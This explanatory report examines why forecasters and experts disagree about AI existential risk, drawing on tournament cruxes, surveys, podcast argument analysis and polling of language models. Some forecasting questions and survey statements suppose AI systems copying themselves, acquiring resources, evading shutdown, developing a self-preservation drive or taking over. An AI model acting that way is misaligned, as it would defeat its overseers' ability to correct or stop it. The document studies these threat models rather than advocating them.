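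| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World output grows by over 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

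The final estimates still differed by a factor of about 170. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them gave the political response to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react.

The definition of existential catastrophe was unusually narrow. It covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that most people survived wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they came to think such a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe that met the definition.

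Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. In a survey at the end, each group could describe the other's best arguments much as the other group did. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out the concerned group's argument that survival requires many things to go right. Soares made the same argument against Carlsmith's six premises. One concerned participant called this way of reasoning "default-failure", and the sceptics' habit of multiplying the steps to extinction "default-success".

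### How the researchers scored a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate substantially. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidates, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. For each of the most promising, participants gave the chance of a "yes" and their estimate of existential risk if the answer was yes. Their estimate after a "no" can be calculated from these figures and their current estimate, because the current estimate has to equal the average of the "yes" and "no" estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is.

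The first score is the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. Uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

which is zero when *p* is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. If *c* is the chance of a yes, and the estimate becomes *p*₁ after a yes and *p*₀ after a no, then

score = 1 − [*c* H(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) H(*p*₀)] ÷ H(*p*)

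In the report's example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The question scores about 2% for her, where 100% would mean that knowing the answer would make her certain whether the catastrophe was going to happen. Such a score was typical of the better questions. Even when the researchers picked the best question for each individual, the median score was 5% in the concerned group and just under 10% among the sceptics.

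A second score measures whether an answer would bring two people's views closer together. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The report works through the answers of two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael.

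| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Averaging the odds that Blake and Yael give to a yes gives a combined chance of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or a little under 22 points, about one point less than now. On the report's logarithmic scale, the question reduces their disagreement by 5.35%.

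A yes would move the two people's estimates further apart. Most of the expected agreement comes from a no, which would reassure Yael. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but gave a yes only a 1% chance.

Low scores are partly unavoidable for people with low estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already gives 0.1%. The 5% figure therefore means that neither group expected any one question answered by 2030 to settle the matter, not that evidence can't change minds. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once. With so few participants, the ranking of many questions could be due to chance.

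### The three assumptions among the cruxes

One of the stronger questions, a direct test of continuity, was whether the computing power needed to match the best AI performance in some major field would fall a hundredfold within a month by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 15% chance and would raise their risk estimate to 32% if it happened. The median sceptic gave it a 2% chance and would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%. Both groups would see such a jump as a sign of higher risk, so they disagree mainly about whether to expect one.

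Participants were much less sure how chances to correct mistakes would affect the risk. One question asked about two separate events, by 2030, in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Concerned participants who spent ten minutes on a version of this question gave a median risk estimate of 37% after such events. When they spent about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than if the events never happened. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Deadly failures are evidence that AI is dangerous, but they could also lead people to act in time, and even participants who had thought hard about AI risk disagreed about which effect was larger.

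General progress in AI capability had surprisingly little effect on the estimates. The median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. The median concerned participant's estimate would be slightly lower if AI solved them. Judging by those answers, the proofs of 2026 should have done little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

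### Why the sceptics were sceptical

The researchers defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of intellectual work. Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought it very likely by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans was 405 years later than the concerned group's, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

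The sceptics' reasons involve all three assumptions. Some expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent. Many thought that the last few per cent of tasks, and physical work, would hold AI back for a long time after it had mastered the rest. They also expected people to respond to danger. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but that people wouldn't deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

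Part of the disagreement is about when bad outcomes would happen. The researchers also asked about a wider set of outcomes, including a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these at 35% before 2100, 3% in the century after that and 1% in the following eight centuries. For the same periods, the sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%. Over the full thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. A person who expects a slow takeoff can therefore seem optimistic when a question covers only the years before 2100.

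Other sources of disagreement lie outside the three assumptions. Sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill every human, however capable the AI. When the question changed from existential catastrophe to the death of 60% of people, the ratio between the groups' estimates fell from about 170 to 32. The groups also started from different precedents. Sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

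A disagreement about evidence underlies these precedents. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change.

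A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggests that the concerned group has to argue for its forecast, as would anyone who predicts a break with history. Another replies that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The reply has some force, but those people earned their records mostly on questions that were open for months rather than decades.

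### What podcast guests disagree about

Twenty-two people chosen for their disagreement may not be typical. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied a more public debate, the interviews in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2018 to March 2026). They split each guest's arguments about AI into conclusions and premises, paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by different speakers (9,182 pairs), and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They called a disagreement a root if it didn't depend on another disagreement.

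| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers make such claims |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Two-thirds of the roots of disagreement were about what will happen or what causes what, and a small share were about definitions. The guests constantly cited facts but rarely disagreed about them.

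These categories describe the form of a claim and not its subject, so they can't show by themselves that the three assumptions matter. "Causes and effects" includes LeCun's claim that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages the way a spam filter does. The individual comparisons are more useful. Between LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates are about as far apart as estimates can be, the analysis found three root disagreements:

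- whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether a large number of well-behaved AI systems could make catastrophic failures recoverable
- whether the historical pattern of people developing countermeasures applies when the harm is irreversible

The first disagreement is about whether AI capabilities will grow continuously, and the other two are about chances to correct mistakes. If the two men settled the first, four further disagreements between them would disappear. Neither thinks extinction would be acceptable, so their dispute is not about values.

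Architecture comes up more clearly across the whole set of interviews. Twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans. But ten speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and others argued that because people design AI, it lacks the dangerous drives that evolution gave humans.

Language models did nearly all of this coding. DeepSeek and Claude each analysed the material independently, and GPT-4.1 compared their work and made the final decision at every step. Two doctoral students first extracted arguments by hand from 30 of the model-written summaries, then reviewed the models' versions. They accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, had minor reservations about four and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from summaries, but weaker evidence for the percentages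 in the table, which depend on later decisions about which claims conflict and which conflicts are roots. For those steps, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another, which would not reveal mistakes the models shared.

A podcast also records what people say in public. A guest may leave out the reason that first convinced them, or may have reached a conclusion before finding the premises for it.

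### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, several of which closely match assumptions about architecture and correcting mistakes. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

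| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think it would have no goals of its own, that someone could always switch it off and that others exaggerate the risk. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

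The statement about existing methods isn't among the most strongly linked beliefs in Field's analysis. That makes sense, because people who doubt today's methods can reach opposite conclusions about risk. Byrnes and LeCun, for example, both doubt that language models will lead to AGI, but only Byrnes expects a catastrophe, because they disagree about what kind of system will come next.

The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Ignorance may not explain the scepticism, though, because worried people have more reason to read about safety, and the sceptics in the 2023 study hardly changed their views after spending a median of 80 hours on the subject.

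### Who answers

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. If worried people were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate how common worry is. Suppose 20% of the 1,090 were worried, and 20% of the worried people replied but only 7.5% of the others did. The overall response rate would be 10%, but 40% of the replies would come from worried people. The bias could also run the other way, and nobody knows its size. The column for safety researchers covers only about ten people, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the research.

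Selection can change an estimate far more than that. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put nearly the same question to people attending Soares's book talk at Harvard. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40% to 60% band. People who are already worried are more likely to attend a talk titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which removes one of the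 main reasons for optimism about correcting mistakes.

After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median estimate had moved up a band, to between 60% and 80%. The bands exaggerate the change, since the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. A single presentation seems to move newcomers' estimates easily, at least for an evening, but no comparison group heard the opposite case.

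### Changes in wording

The format of an answer can also affect estimates. In research that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. Respondents who were asked for odds of "1 in X" and shown examples of rare events, such as lightning strikes, had a median of 1 in 15 million. That is a 750,000-fold difference, far larger than the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. The effect is probably smaller for superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities. But in a survey of people less used to them, a difference between 0.1% and 0.01% may mean very little.

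Wording also affected the reported results of the institute's newer expert panel, which answers repeated surveys about AI. The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match. The average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which the institute originally reported as the chances the average expert gave each scenario. A predicted vote share isn't a probability, since a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its report to match the question.

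Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario was very ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and the experts had no slower option. A co-author replied that people who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some respondents thought the scenario had already happened. For programming, at least, the scenario no longer looks ambitious, since METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was well above eight hours.

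The institute has also asked the same experts about different conditions, which is more useful for judging the effect of speed. The median expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was about twelve times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. That is a large effect for one assumption, though much smaller than the 170-fold gap between the groups in 2023. The two ratios concern different outcomes and deadlines, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much of the gap speed could explain.

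### Asking language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' answers. When asked for the most likely cause, the models' answers were loss of control over AI 88% of the time.

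The 241 opinions behind this agreement are not independent. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, forecasters or experts. Their 10% estimate lies between the researchers' median and mean, about where one would expect a summary of human opinion to fall. Models released from March 2026 onwards varied less than older ones but didn't give higher estimates.

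More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as repetition of what people have written. The higher estimates might reflect more accurate information about what AI can do, or differences in training. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from a model's training data. Until someone does, the models' answers are better evidence of what people have written about AI risk than of the risk itself.

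### Whether the assumptions cause the estimates

People who expect gradual progress, tool-like AI and many chances to correct mistakes usually give low estimates of existential risk. The assumptions may produce the estimates, or people may choose assumptions to fit a conclusion they already hold. Something else could also produce both. For example, someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments will doubt the case for a sudden takeoff and the case for catastrophe, even if neither belief depends on the other. Friends and colleagues could have a similar effect, since people who work together tend to absorb several of each other's views at once.

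In the 2023 growth forecasts, participants who were concerned about AI expected faster growth than sceptics did, but participants disagreed about whether such growth would mean more risk. Every concerned participant gave at least a 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and no sceptic gave more than 11.2%. This fits Cotra's impression that people who expect more acceleration see more danger. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how such growth would change their estimates of the risk, ten said it would raise them, eight said it would lower them and four said it would make no difference. Six of the eleven concerned participants said it would lower their estimates. They reasoned that if the world had come through a year of explosive growth, people must have found a way to control very powerful AI.

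"What if" questions also have limits, because participants mostly treated each event as evidence about what else would be true in a world where it happened, rather than isolating the event's own effect. A concerned participant can therefore believe that fast growth is dangerous and still lower their estimate of the risk on learning that it has happened.

An experiment could separate these explanations better. Researchers could randomly assign people to read strong evidence about a single assumption, such as how smoothly capabilities have grown, and measure whether their view of that assumption changed and whether their risk estimate changed too. If people came to expect gradual progress but kept the same risk estimate, that estimate would not have depended on how gradual they expected progress to be, whatever they had said in the debate.
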